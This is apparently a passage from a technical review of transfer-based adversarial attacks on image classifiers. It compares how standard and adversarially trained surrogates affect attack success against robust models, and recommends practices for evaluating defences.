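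| Attack | Standard ResNet-50: standard surrogate | Standard ResNet-50: adv. trained surrogate | Adv. trained Swin-L: standard surrogate | Adv. trained Swin-L: adv. trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| DIM | 66.0 | 15.3 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| DIM + TI | 41.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| LGV | 87.4 | 81.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| BASES | 81.1 | 17.9 | 1.3 | 12.6 |

On average across all attacks, the adversarially trained surrogates lowered attack success on the standard target by 35 points and raised it on the adversarially trained targets by 6. The researchers also compared input gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of adversarially trained targets align better with those of adversarially trained surrogates, even when the architectures are very different.

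The loss on the standard target conflicts with the results of Awad and colleagues, whose adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both groups of targets. As with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the reason may be that the surrogate was designed to withstand perturbations as large as the attack allows. Repeating the surrogate comparison at ε = 16 would test this explanation, but the paper reports it only at ε = 4.

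LGV is the exception, and it supports the explanation based on robustness. Its extra training removes the surrogate's robustness, so the networks it collects have a robust accuracy of 0%. LGV therefore keeps most of its success on the standard target and gains almost nothing on Swin-L.

BASES's 12.6% is the best result against Swin-L in this experiment, but it depends on a closely related surrogate, Swin-B, which comes from the same research group and had the same kind of training. An attacker without a surrogate this similar to the target would probably do worse.

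Better attack algorithms also seem to lose most of their benefit when the surrogate and target are both adversarially trained. MI-FGSM, DIM and VMI-FGSM examples made on the adversarially trained surrogate all succeeded between 9.6% and 9.8% of the time against ConvNeXt-L. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept about 70% accuracy against examples from another adversarially trained network, whether the attack used momentum, random resizing or neither. They attribute this to the small images, since momentum did help on ImageNet. But the ImageNet surrogate was a standard ResNet-152, and the ConvNeXt-L results suggest that the surrogate's robustness may be the better explanation.

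### Adjusting the surrogate by degrees

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, measured the trade-off more finely by changing one surrogate gradually. Their attack averages the loss over random variations of both the surrogate's weights and its input:

(1/MS) · Σⱼ Σₖ L( f(x_adv + eₖ; wⱼ), y )

Here wⱼ is one of M sampled sets of weights and eₖ is one of S samples of input noise. With M = S = 5, each iteration uses 25 gradients. The attack runs for 50 iterations at ε = 8.

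Before the attack, Li and colleagues fine-tune a standard ResNet-50 surrogate so that its loss stays low under small, harmful changes to its weights and input. A parameter λ sets the size of the input changes. Training against these changes is close to adversarial training, so a larger λ should make the surrogate more robust.

They tested the images on ten standard models, including convolutional networks, transformers and an MLP-Mixer, and on five adversarially trained ones. Of the adversarially trained models, a ConvNeXt-B, a Swin-B and a ViT-B with a convolutional stem come from RobustBench and have robust accuracies of about 55%. The other two, a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, have about 35%. The table gives average success rates when the fine-tuning varied only the input.

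| λ | Ten standard targets | Five adv. trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 71.2% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 66.0% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 47.4% | 22.7% |

Fine-tuning with λ up to 1 raises attack success on both standard and adversarially trained models. Beyond that, success keeps rising on adversarially trained models but falls on standard ones, much as Springer and colleagues found when they varied the surrogate's training budget. With λ = 5 and several settings for the weights, success was 66% to 68% on standard models and 18% to 20% on adversarially trained ones.

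Raising λ from 1 to 5 loses 8.3 points on standard targets and gains 6.4 on adversarially trained ones. This is a net gain only if the chance of facing an adversarially trained target is above about 57%. For cross-frequency meta-optimisation on the older networks, the corresponding threshold was about 15%. The attacks differ, but the comparison suggests that favouring adversarially trained targets is less worthwhile when those targets are strong.

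Li and colleagues adjusted their other settings separately for each λ, so the table does not fully isolate the effect of λ. The absolute rates on adversarially trained targets may also be too high. All the standard models classified the clean test images correctly, but Li and colleagues do not report whether the adversarially trained ones did. Errors on clean images would add the same amount to every row, so they would not affect the rise from 10.9% to 22.7%.

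The attack was far more successful against randomised smoothing, a different defence, and fooled a ResNet-50 that used it 85% of the time. An average over "defended models" can therefore be misleading.

### Evidence on frequency

Recent white-box studies suggest that multi-step adversarial training also leaves models vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) added the frequency components of adversarial examples to clean images in stages. The middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage to standard models, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of the damage to adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-28-10 models.

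The contrast may be milder on ImageNet. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that white-box perturbations at ε = 4 for a standard ViT-B/16 relied less on high frequencies than those for a standard CIFAR-10 model. They still relied more on middle frequencies than perturbations for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16.

Neither result shows that restricting a transfer attack to low frequencies helps against such models. Kouni and colleagues tested transfer to RobustBench models with a frequency-based attack, but its perturbations have a different size limit from those of the attacks it is compared with, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of frequency. None of these studies repeats Sharma and colleagues' mask experiment, or the switch between AFM and LF-AFM, on RobustBench's ImageNet models. The closest evidence is the smoothing comparison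 in *RobustBlack*.

### What this means for testing a defence

Studies should report results for standard and adversarially trained targets separately. Averaged over all 15 of Li and colleagues' targets, success falls from 54% at λ = 1 to 51% at λ = 5, which makes the attack look slightly worse even though its success on the adversarially trained models rises by nearly half. Models that contain a standard network, such as the combined model in *RobustBlack* or a standard classifier behind an input-cleaning step, should form their own group. Studies should also give each target's error rate on clean images, or test only on images that the target classifies correctly.

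Testing at a single budget and number of iterations can rank defences wrongly. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dong and colleagues, one adversarially trained model was more accurate than another under white-box attack at a budget of about 13 on the 0–255 scale, but less accurate at about 38. They recommend plotting accuracy against both the budget and the number of iterations. For transfer attacks, the curves should include the budget used in training as well as 16, where low-frequency perturbations are also easier to see.

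The surrogates should include at least one that is about as robust as the target, preferably with a similar architecture and training method. They should also include a standard model, because attacks made with a standard surrogate revealed the combined model's weakness.

The failure of a single transfer attack does not show that a model is robust. At ε = 4, MI-FGSM fooled the adversarially trained Swin-L 0.5% of the time when it used a standard surrogate and 8.9% when it used an adversarially trained one. Square, which only queries the model, succeeded 8.7% of the time, and AutoAttack, which has full access to the model, succeeded 26% of the time.
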